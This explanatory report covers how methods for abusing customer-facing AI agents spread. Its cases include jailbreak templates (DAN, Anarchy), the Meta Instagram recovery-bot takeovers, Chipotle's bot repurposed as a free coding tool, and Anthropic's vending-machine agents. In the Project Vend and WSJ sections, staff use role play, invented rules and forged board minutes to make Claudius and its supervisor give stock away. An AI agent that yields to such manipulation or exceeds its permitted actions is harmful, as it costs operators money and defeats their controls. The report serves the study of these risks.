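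### A bug or a badly designed agent

Meta wrote to Nebraska that its whole AI assistant, called High Touch Support, "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". This explains why a plain request was enough and why the same steps worked on one account after another. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form using the same code would have sent the same links.

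One missing comparison could lose somebody their account partly because of what the chatbot was allowed to do. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection. He objects to Meta connecting a chatbot to the entire recovery process, so that a single request could take an account from its owner. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift made a similar point to Reuters, in a report that Inside Retail carried: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

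These explanations are compatible. The bug let the wrong email address through, and the design had no other safeguard against a thief except 2FA, which many owners had never turned on. Meta's wording is still rather convenient for the company. The assistant was meant to return accounts to their owners, but it gave thousands of them to other people. That counts as working as intended only if checking the email address was not part of the assistant's job.

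Persuasion seems to have played little part in the takeovers, though other experts blame the gullibility of chatbots. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Tests of agents under pressure from dishonest customers generally support his view, but in the video that 404 Media describes, the hacker simply asks. A model that was harder to manipulate would probably have passed the same request to the same faulty code, unless it also had access to the address on file.

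Staffing may also have contributed, though no public evidence connects Meta's job cuts to this bug. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. He blamed Instagram's engineers for using AI for everything while having no incentive to care about security. Meta had recently laid off more than 8,000 people, and Android Authority mentions unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%.

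### After the shutdown

Some owners got their accounts back much more easily than others. Wong told Reuters that it took her five to ten minutes. MacRumors reports that other victims couldn't get the assistant to return their accounts and had no way to reach a human.

In its notice of 12 June, Meta warned users that the intruder might have read their direct messages and entered any Facebook or Threads account they had linked to Instagram. The Maine office lists 19 June as the date Meta notified consumers, almost three weeks after the discovery, and records that the company offered no identity theft protection. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

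Meta's shares fell by more than 5% after the news. Reuters linked the drop to the hack, but investors were already worried about the company's spending on AI, and one day's price change isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Class Action U, a website that recruits clients for lawsuits, invited affected users to join a possible class action, but no suit over the takeovers had become public by early December 2026. Meta had promised Nebraska that it would review similar recovery systems across its platforms, but no technical post-mortem had become public by then. A post-mortem could show what happened on 17 April, how Meta finally noticed, and how many accounts thieves took on each of the 44 days.

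## How a method is written down and passed on

The hackers who hijacked Instagram accounts taught each other the method on Telegram, with screenshots and videos. How much the next person must work out alone depends on the form in which a method is shared. A screenshot shows that something worked once. A template supplies the exact words and leaves a blank for whatever the user wants. A video can also show the steps outside the chat window, and a program can carry out the whole method for someone who doesn't understand it.

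### A weekend of screenshots

On 16 December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he noticed that ChatGPT powered the chat window and wondered how general the bot was. He asked it to write a program, and it did. His screenshots drew thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon. Hours later someone copied them to X, where they went viral. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* reports on another copy posted to Threads.

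The screenshots showed people that the bot would do odd things, and many of them tried ideas of their own. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* reports that Colin Fraser posed as a manager of the dealership and got the bot to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a luxury weekend at a resort. Chris Bakke told the bot to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. Business Insider pointed out that the promise wasn't legally binding.

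Fullpath, the company that built the bot, found out on the Sunday. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, got an automatic alert about unusual traffic on a client's website, and moments later an employee shared a tweet about the prank. The Decoder reports that the dealership added a filter, which one user got around by posing as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fullpath shut the bot down on that site.

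Fullpath's account of the weekend changed within days. It told The Autopian that people had made more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat and that it had thwarted every one. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, put the hacking attempts in the hundreds and said they had all failed. He used the figure of 3,000 for attempts to make the bot say silly things, and said 99% of those had failed. Fullpath had an interest in making its product look robust, and the same post offered readers a free trial. Business Insider looked at part of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused, though "often" could mean much less than 99% of the time.

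Taken at face value, the vendor's figures leave about 30 successes. That was enough, because people post the exchange that worked and delete the rest. To anyone scrolling through X that Sunday, the bot appeared to comply every time. They couldn't see the hours of refusals that Horwitz described finding in the logs.

### Templates

Jailbreak prompts for general chatbots are often long. The ones people shared in 2023 averaged 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so people posted them as text to copy rather than as screenshots, which readers would have to retype. In the best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, the user tells ChatGPT to play a character who is free of OpenAI's rules, then adds a question. Only the fixed instructions take skill to write, so a user can copy them and add any question without understanding why they work.

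A newcomer still has to find a template that currently works. JailbreakChat, a website that opened in early 2023, made this easy. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), members uploaded prompts, which were briefly vetted, and other members voted them up if they worked and down if they failed. The site ranked prompts by net votes. Members could change their votes later, so a prompt could drop in the ranking after a developer blocked it.

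### The jailbreak prompts of 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, the foundational study of how templates spread, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 places: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by the tags users had given them, then checked them by hand. This left 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts.

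Most of the contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak prompt only once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If their prompts don't overlap, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of all the prompts. The most active user, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

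Shen and colleagues then grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families were shared by two accounts in two places and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones were shared by 24 accounts in seven places and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts encourage people to copy and vary them. This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because a family with more prompts will almost inevitably have more accounts and last longer.

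New families generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. This pattern was weakening by the end of the study. From September 2023, websites contributed more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts, and some families started there. Users of sites such as FlowGPT had begun to package a prompt together with a model, so that a visitor could just start typing. The older communities increasingly advertised these packages.

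The "Anarchy" family spread far more slowly. It first appeared on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found members explicitly asking each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The last Anarchy prompt in their data dates from 17 days after the family reached Reddit, although they kept collecting for months. That fits the members' fears, but it is a single family, and other things could have ended it.

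Discord servers are closed channels, but the six in the study were not very secret. Shen and colleagues found them through a public directory and chose from the 20 with the most members. A group of a dozen friends would not have appeared in the data, nor would a method that never leaked. The typical delay before a closed method becomes public could therefore be much longer than these figures.

All 1,405 prompts were for general chatbots. Millions of people are interested in a trick that works on ChatGPT, far more than the customers interested in a flaw in the voucher shop's agent, so a shop will rarely attract volunteers who refine a method for 250 days. A 400-word template also won't fit into a chat window that accepts only short messages. Even where it fits, it may not help, since DAN did no better than simply asking when IBM's researchers tried it on a simulated airline agent. The pattern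 of many people posting once and a few refining methods persistently seems more likely to hold for customer-facing agents, because it also appears in many other online communities.

### Later counts

The audience for jailbreaks grew quickly after 2023. Reddit's main jailbreak forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and about 141,000 by May 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025). Most members of a large forum only read, so the number of people writing prompts probably grew less.

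For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system that watched Reddit, Discord, X and the code-sharing site GitHub for new methods. It gathered 198 between January and May 2025, and they tested these on nine commercial models. The total isn't comparable with the 1,405 from 2023, because their filters were much stricter and discarded most of what they found. Psychological attacks, such as role play and invented stories, worked significantly better than technical ones, such as disguising a request in code, and a story is also easier to pass on than an encoding trick.

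Methods in this collection transferred poorly from one model to another. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that their most effective prompts for ChatGPT also worked more than 90% of the time on four other models. Developers have trained their models against well-known templates since 2023, which may explain some of the difference. A method from a public forum may well fail against an operator's agent, but a crowd of people will try it and find out. Gasmi and colleagues watched only public Discord servers, so their data provide even less information about closed groups than the 2023 study does.

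### Video

Some methods include steps that a user can't paste into a chat, such as faking a location in the Instagram takeovers. A video can show these steps in order, and then the result. A video is also harder to fake than a screenshot, although AI tools are narrowing the difference.

People may be able to copy a spoken method just from hearing the story, without a demonstration. In July 2026, Bjella (2026) reported in *Man Goes To Wendy's. Then He Orders 10,000 Cups Of Water* that a customer of the burger chain Wendy's had used an absurdly large order of water to get past its drive-through voice agent to an employee. The same trick at Taco Bell, with an order of 18,000 cups, had made the news about eleven months earlier. The Wendy's customer may have thought of it himself, but coverage of the Taco Bell clip had already spread the idea, and nothing in it was specific to Taco Bell.

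### Chipotle's bot becomes a coding tool

In the Chipotle case of 2026, it took about three months to go from screenshots to software, and the company disputes how the case began. In March, a post circulated that seemed to show Pepper, the restaurant chain's support bot, answering a programming question. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) took the example from a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, head of Docket, which sells tools for testing AI agents, and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

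Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told the magazine CIO that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that Evans didn't respond when asked what Pepper did use and why the company thought the image was fake. The apparent original poster didn't respond either. CIO's reporters also tested a similar claim about Amazon and got its customer service bot to stray from shopping in the same way.

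Then two developers turned the claim about Pepper into a program. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from June, reports that Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server and built software that connects to the server directly. Developers normally pay to use a language model and need an API key, a code that identifies them for billing, but Soltan's software didn't need one. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, built the connection into a copy of OpenCode, a popular free coding assistant, gave it Chipotle's colours and released it on GitHub as ChipotlAI Max.

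To copy the March screenshot, a reader had to open Chipotle's chat and think of a question that would get the bot to do more than take burrito orders, whereas a user of ChipotlAI Max could work in an ordinary coding program and never see a Chipotle page. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* (2026) reports that on 2 June the project was on the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and had 63 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Two days later Gizmodo counted 824 stars and dozens of copies of the code. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't show that someone ran the program, and nobody has published how many people used it or how much computing they took.

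By then the software had stopped working. Gizmodo writes that Chipotle quickly changed Pepper so that outsiders could no longer use it this way. The weakness of passing on a method as software is that every copy depends on the same connection, so the operator can disable them all with one change, until somebody writes an update.

The March screenshot is unproven, and Chipotle may be right that someone faked it. The company's broader claim that Pepper can't write code is harder to believe after June. Soltan and Dezendorf published their work under their own names, and any of several hundred interested programmers could have exposed a hoax. Chipotle would also have had little reason to change the bot if it couldn't do what they said. Still, Gizmodo doesn't report running the program and quotes nobody from Chipotle. The claim about Amazon holds up best when a reporter checks it.

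Dezendorf also invited others to do the same to more companies. His project page explained how to connect other support bots, and Gizmodo names Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia among the targets. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, adds Nordstrom and IKEA. Lockhart, in *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI*, describes the invitation as a bounty hunt that people are already working on, but gives no example of a second bot they got running.

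This invitation may have exposed Dezendorf to more legal risk than the program did. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, compared using Pepper for code to taking too many free samples at a supermarket, and the experts Gizmodo interviewed thought a hacking prosecution was highly unlikely. But Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, said Dezendorf had helped establish intent by offering a template for others to copy, and that each new target would add another company with a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo it was "definitely not legal".

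### Why people keep a method closed or publish it

Someone who finds a flaw has the most reason to keep it secret when other users compete for the same thing, as the Instagram thieves did for short account names. Free answers from a support bot don't run out, so a second user doesn't affect the first until the operator notices. The main reason to keep quiet is therefore fear of a patch. Members of the "Anarchy" servers acted on that fear, and Chipotle reportedly closed off Pepper quickly, which suggests the fear is reasonable.

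Secrecy can also preserve a method's price, since a seller can charge for it only while buyers can't read it for free. However, there is little evidence of a market in methods for abusing companies' agents. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting and attributed this to the generally low level of technical skill there. From January 2026, forum members increasingly asked for and advertised AI services and "skills", ready-made packages that extend what an AI agent can do. They apparently want something ready to use, and a method in the form of software would suit them better than a clever prompt. For now, criminals seem to earn more by selling what a flaw yields, such as stolen account names, than by selling the method.

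Keeping a secret in a group is difficult because any member can reveal it. A person who found one trick by accident has no stock of methods to protect and may enjoy the attention. White had nothing to lose by posting his screenshots, since he didn't rely on the car dealer's chatbot for programming. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that ChipotlAI Max "started as a joke", after he had seen other posts about Pepper go viral. He hoped that Chipotle would be amused and propose a marketing deal. By publishing it, he lost his free computing within days, so he presumably valued the attention more.

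Joking often turns into protest. Dezendorf also complained that people want far more AI than they can afford, and he thought this was why the project appealed to people. According to CX Foundation, Ashley Beauchamp, the DPD customer who published the rude poem written by the delivery firm's chatbot, had been unable to reach a human. On social media, people use a short, well-known template to challenge accounts they suspect of being bots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) treats this as a form of resistance and notes that everyone can see the exchange and that a wrong accusation does little harm. This kind of protest has to be public to have any effect, so a protester will publish a method even if it is certain to be patched as a result.

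### What press coverage adds

News stories carry a method to people who don't read programmers' forums, sometimes with encouragement to try it. According to its summary, Bjella's article explains how the Wendy's customer reached an employee "and how you can, too". Three days after Gizmodo's story, InternetUA's *Спеціально для програмістів. Розробник перетворив чат-бота Chipotle на безкоштовного ШІ-помічника* (2026) retold it in Ukrainian, for readers who live far from any Chipotle restaurant but can reach its chatbot online.

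Reporters also join in, if only to check the facts. The Autopian's writer tried the Watsonville bot without success on the Sunday, when Fullpath had mostly locked it down. He then asked another Chevrolet dealer's bot for an electric Blazer at one dollar, and it refused. To the operator, these messages would have looked like any other prank, and Fullpath's total of 3,000 attempts may well include some from journalists.

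The harm a news story does depends largely on whether the flaw still works when the story is published. Gizmodo's readers learned about ChipotlAI Max after Chipotle had reportedly disabled it, so the story could only give them the idea and a list of other companies to try. Lockhart chose not to link to the project page, though he named four of the retailers on its list. Amazon was in a worse position. On 24 March CX Foundation reproduced a post recommending the company's support bot as a way to use Claude for free, and wrote that Amazon hadn't tightened it up. More than two weeks later, CIO reported that the trick had worked for its own journalists. Someone who finds a method on a forum has to wonder whether it is outdated or a hoax, and these two articles had removed both doubts.

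## Why ordinary users join in

Readers who believe a public method works still have to decide whether to use it. Few would have searched for the flaw themselves, because searching takes hours, usually produces nothing, and can feel like an attack on the company. A post on the deals forum spares them the work, and the replies make taking a second voucher seem normal.

Encouragement alone has a modest but measurable effect on dishonesty. *Replication Report* re-analyses a laboratory experiment in which Leib and colleagues (2024) gave people advice before a task that tempted them to cheat. Advice to cheat raised dishonesty by about 15% compared with no advice, while advice to be honest had no significant effect. The re-analysis used the original data, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show that a new group would behave the same way. A shared method goes further than advice because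 it tells readers exactly what to do.

### What people get out of it

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). All of them tried to make language models misbehave, some as a job but most in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out.

Most of the interviewees did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Others were curious whether a model would do a particular thing, and one described getting stuck for an hour or two on an experiment he hadn't really meant to start. People like this probably do an operator little harm, since they can stop once they have been amused or found their answer.

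Many interviewees also mentioned social credit. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a hip-hop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. The second person to post the same joke gets less attention, so people who want status have a reason to vary a method.

The interviewees with a grievance mostly distrusted AI companies. One man wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI did not have his models under control. Customers tend to have more mundane grievances. The DPD customer with the rude poem and the man who ordered 18,000 waters at Taco Bell both wanted to reach a human, and anyone stuck with an unhelpful bot has the same motive.

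Money hardly features among the motives, apart from salaries and the hope of a job. But it clearly drove the Instagram thieves. Unlike a joke, money keeps its appeal with repetition, because the tenth £10 voucher is worth as much as the first.

These interviews are better evidence about people who find methods than about people who copy them, because Inie and colleagues approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each of them for more names. The interviewees described themselves as harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. But the interviews show how the pastime can reach outsiders. It takes only ordinary language, and one interviewee had challenged friends and family to get a chatbot to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead.

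### Whether people cheat machines more readily

To get a second voucher from a human agent, a customer has to lie to somebody who may think less of them for it. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) tested how much this matters. In the study, 468 people from a student volunteer pool in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results, some to a person and others to a machine. They were paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning toss they reported, and nobody could check the reports.

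If everyone reported honestly, wins would average 50%. A group that reports 60% has presumably reported 10 of every 50 losing tosses as wins, a cheating rate of 20%.

| Who or what took the report | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 54% | 8% |
| A person, by text chat | 56% | 12% |
| An automated line with a recorded voice | 60% | 20% |
| An online form | 62% | 23% |

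People cheated about three times as much with the form as on the call. Using recordings of the experimenters' own voices on the automated line made little difference. Maréchal and colleagues think people care less about their image when no person is listening. In support of this, 21% of those who reported to a machine claimed a suspicious eight or more wins, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person. More believable totals of six or seven were about equally common in both groups.

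In a second experiment, 380 new participants chose between the call and the form, and split almost evenly. For each extra win they had reported in an earlier round, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to pick the form. If customers behave the same way, the less honest ones will be more likely to choose the bot when a company offers both a bot and a phone line to a human.

Recorded prompts from 2014 are very different from a voice agent that holds a conversation. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* reports four studies in which people were more willing to behave unethically towards AI and robots because they expected to feel less guilty. Humanlike features reduced the effect. A natural-sounding agent might therefore make some users behave better, although the human voice in Zurich didn't.

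Newer experiments have found smaller or narrower effects. In *No one is watching* (July 2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo asked 128 people in Britain to imagine that a shop's support chat had given them a 30% discount on a laptop instead of 10%. Their willingness to keep the extra £200 averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if an AI had made the mistake and 4.7 if an employee had. The difference was barely statistically significant. In a later experiment with 196 people, it shrank to about half a point and was no longer significant. When those participants had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the error, whether an AI or an employee had made the mistake made no significant difference either.

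Another of their experiments, with 241 people, did find an effect, but its figures are doubtful. The paper gives an average of 6.56 with a standard deviation of 2.53, which is impossible on the seven-point scale it describes.

Their pilot study comes closest to a case where users share a method. In it, a traveller has lost luggage worth £500, and a friend tells him that the airline pays claims of up to £1,500 without checking the contents. The 94 participants guessed, on average, that he would claim £726 if an employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did. So they expected him to overclaim by £226 even with a human, and by only £81 more with an AI. Everyone read the friend's tip, so the study can't show how much of the overclaiming was due to it.

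People may also behave differently when a machine, rather than a person, might catch them. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students in Germany draw a numbered card in private and report the number. The students knew that a higher number could pay more and that a human or an algorithm might check. When they knew the rules for checking, 48% lied to the human and 49% to the algorithm. When the rules were secret, 40% lied to the human and 58% to the algorithm. With only about 40 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but the lies to the algorithm were significantly bigger. Under the secret rules, 47% of the students facing the algorithm claimed the highest number, compared with 21% of those facing the human.

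Customers, like people facing the secret rules in the German study, seldom know what a company's agent checks until they learn it from a shared method. If the study's result carries over, dealing with a machine may embolden the person who finds a flaw more than the people who copy the method.

Software puts another step between the user and the act. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, in which people acted less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. Getting a machine to cheat for you is different from cheating a machine, but someone who runs a program like ChipotlAI Max is arguably doing both.

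Like forum readers, the participants in all these experiments didn't have to look for the opportunity, because the researchers gave it to them. They differ from people committing fraud in that the sums were small or imaginary and the worst penalty was a smaller payout. A real customer often leaves a name, an address and a payment card with the shop, and may fear losing the account or being prosecuted. The experiments support the view that many people will keep money an agent gives them by mistake, and that some are more willing to do so when the agent is a machine. They don't justify assuming that a company's fraud losses will triple when it replaces staff with a bot.

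### How one person's decision depends on others

People also watch what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

Suppose that 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but the riot would end with one participant because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters before joining.

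The two crowds are almost identical, and their average thresholds differ by a hundredth of a point. But an observer who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful. If only one person abuses a flaw in the voucher shop's agent, the owner may make the same mistake and decide that the customers are honest, then lose the whole budget to a similar flaw the following month.

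One person's reluctance is less of an obstacle in a large open forum than in a closed group of a few dozen. Among 10,000 readers, many will join after seeing only one or two others exploit the flaw, so somebody will be willing to go second.

But large crowds can tip suddenly too. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, only about 4 people join. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. The second crowd has the same average threshold but a few more people willing to start early. The same jump occurs if the thresholds are percentages of a much larger crowd.

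Motives probably affect how early people join in abusing an AI agent. A curious person may try it alone, someone who wants a voucher may wait for a few reports that the method works, and a nervous customer may wait until there are hundreds of others to hide among. Readers can't see how many people have used a method, only how many say they have, so one person posting from several accounts could supply the early "participants" that others are waiting for. At Watsonville, the screenshots served as the signal that others were taking part.

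Nobody seems to have measured such thresholds for any customer-facing agent, so the model is only a possible explanation for why similar flaws can lead to different outcomes. It also leaves out people who hurry because they expect a patch, and people who stay away because a crowd will bring one sooner.

### An AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic reports that they "immediately tried to get it to misbehave".

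The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but it handled prices much worse. Staff talked it into numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted them. One employee's joking request for a tungsten cube set off a run of orders for metal objects, which the agent sold below cost. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After a customer questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

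Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and a supervising agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled. The supervisor ran on the same model as Claudius and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

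It also helped that staff grew tired of haggling, though many moved on to other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the supervisor, and the agent ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Eventually even the new tricks slowed down, perhaps because the novelty was wearing off, so Anthropic invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to attack the agent instead. Amusement can evidently run out, at least where the prizes are snacks and the same few people keep playing.

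### Seventy journalists and one vending machine

The newspaper's trial began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. Joanna Stern ran it and described it in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touchscreen. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it by hand and trusted customers to pay.

At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and the agent stuck to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince the agent that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine in a basement at Moscow State University. After hours and more than 140 messages, it declared a free-for-all, which it meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and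 told the agent it was breaking that rule. He demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

Around the same time, the agent approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. Its losses soon exceeded $1,000, although Stern's team returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervisor agent, Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with a forged document saying that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour Cash, and after the two agents discussed them, the supervisor accepted the board's decision and everything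 became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, had filled up. After so much conversation, the agent may have lost track of its original goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude.

### What sharing one agent changes

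The journalists shared a single set of prices, so when one person got the agent to lower them, everyone benefited. Barry needed to persuade the agent only once, and his colleagues could take free snacks without learning how he did it. In an ordinary support chat, Long's 140 messages would have won a concession only for her, unless the agent had given her a code that other people could use.

The users also shared one conversation history. Each trick stayed in the text the model read before replying, so Barry's demand may have worked partly because Long had already got the agent to accept a day of free goods. Most companies avoid this by starting a fresh conversation for each customer. An agent in a group chat can't do this, and Fortnite's Darth Vader also replied to several players at once.

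Still, the trial can't show that sharing a history caused the collapse, because the number of attackers, the volume of text and the time available all grew with the channel. The number of attackers alone could explain it. If each user independently had a 3% chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14% with five users and 88% with seventy. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving 70 people a separate chat each and comparing the results with those from a shared channel, but the newsroom trial had no such control group.

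The trial is also poor evidence on whether ordinary customers would join in. Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack the agent, so nobody had to wait for others to go first or worry about the consequences. Journalists are also practised at asking awkward questions. The trial does show that a determined minority can get free goods for everyone else. Stern credits only Long and Barry with making the goods free, which left the rest of the channel with little to do except collect them.

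### Later shops

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, dates the opening of one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, to April 2026. A shop that serves passers-by should be a better test of how ordinary people behave than a newsroom full of invited attackers, but Andon Market had no customers in September, according to the full headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

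Newer models may be harder to talk into giving away stock, but a model can bargain hard with other sellers and still give in to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to refuse customers with a good story in TACT-Bench. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, describes a July 2026 simulation in which the same model ran a vending machine in competition with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. It persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

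## How fast abuse grows once a method is public

Thresholds for joining help explain why some methods catch on and others die out. Once a method catches on, how fast it spreads depends largely on how people hear about it. Each user may tell or show a few others, who then do the same, or a single source, such as a news story or an account with millions of followers, may reach a huge audience at once.

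Person-to-person spread starts slowly, because few people know the method, and speeds up until most people who might be interested have heard about it. A broadcast brings in the most newcomers within hours, and fewer arrive after that. Most campaigns involve both, as at Watsonville, where the screenshots spread on Mastodon before somebody copied them to X.

### A model that includes both routes

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model for forecasting sales of new products, such as colour televisions. It combines the two routes in one formula:

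F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here t is the number of hours since the method became public, and F(t) is the share of potential users who have used it by then. The constant e is about 2.718. The number p measures broadcast, and q measures imitation.

The formula follows from assuming that each person who hasn't joined yet does so at a rate of p + qF(t) per hour. At the start nobody has used the method, so F is zero and only the broadcast brings people in. When half the potential users have joined, imitation adds q/2 to the rate.

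As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people could use the double-voucher trick, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.3 per hour. In the first hour, about 120 people take a second voucher, most of them because they saw the original post. The total reaches about 1,700 after 6 hours, 10,700 after 12 and 82,000 after 24. Growth is fastest just before the 19-hour mark, when half of them have taken a second voucher and about 7,500 more are doing so each hour.

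If each person takes one extra £10 voucher, the cost of an hour's delay depends heavily on when it happens. Leaving the function on from the sixth hour to the seventh costs the shop about £6,800, compared with £33,000 from the twelfth to the thirteenth and £75,000 from the eighteenth to the nineteenth. The hourly cost then falls because fewer people are left to learn the trick. In total, the shop loses £107,000 if it repairs the function after 12 hours and £820,000 if it takes 24.

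Small changes in p and q make a big difference to these totals:

| p | q | Users after 6 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 1,700 | 10,700 | 82,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 970 | 3,300 | 19,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 5,600 | 69,300 | Nearly 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 170 | 1,200 | 30,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 14,900 | 56,500 | 98,200 |

A higher q makes abuse spread faster. With q at 0.3, the number of users doubles about every 2.3 hours once imitation takes over, and with q at 0.6 it doubles in half that time. Changing p mostly moves the whole curve earlier or later, and raising it tenfold moves the curve nearly eight hours earlier.

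A news story brings readers in a burst, rather than at the constant rate p implies. The model can handle this too, because the pace at any moment depends only on how many people have already joined. If one post sent 5,000 readers to the voucher shop at once, the campaign would immediately reach a point that would otherwise have taken more than nine hours.

The model assumes a fixed crowd in which everyone eventually joins, each person joins once, and all respond equally to the same total. In practice, readers have different thresholds, some claim vouchers repeatedly, and the operator may end the campaign at any point. Nobody seems to have estimated p and q for the abuse of a customer-facing agent, which would require an hourly count of new abusers from an operator's logs. The formula is therefore better for working out what a delay might cost than for predicting a particular campaign.

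### Grok and the winter of 2025–26

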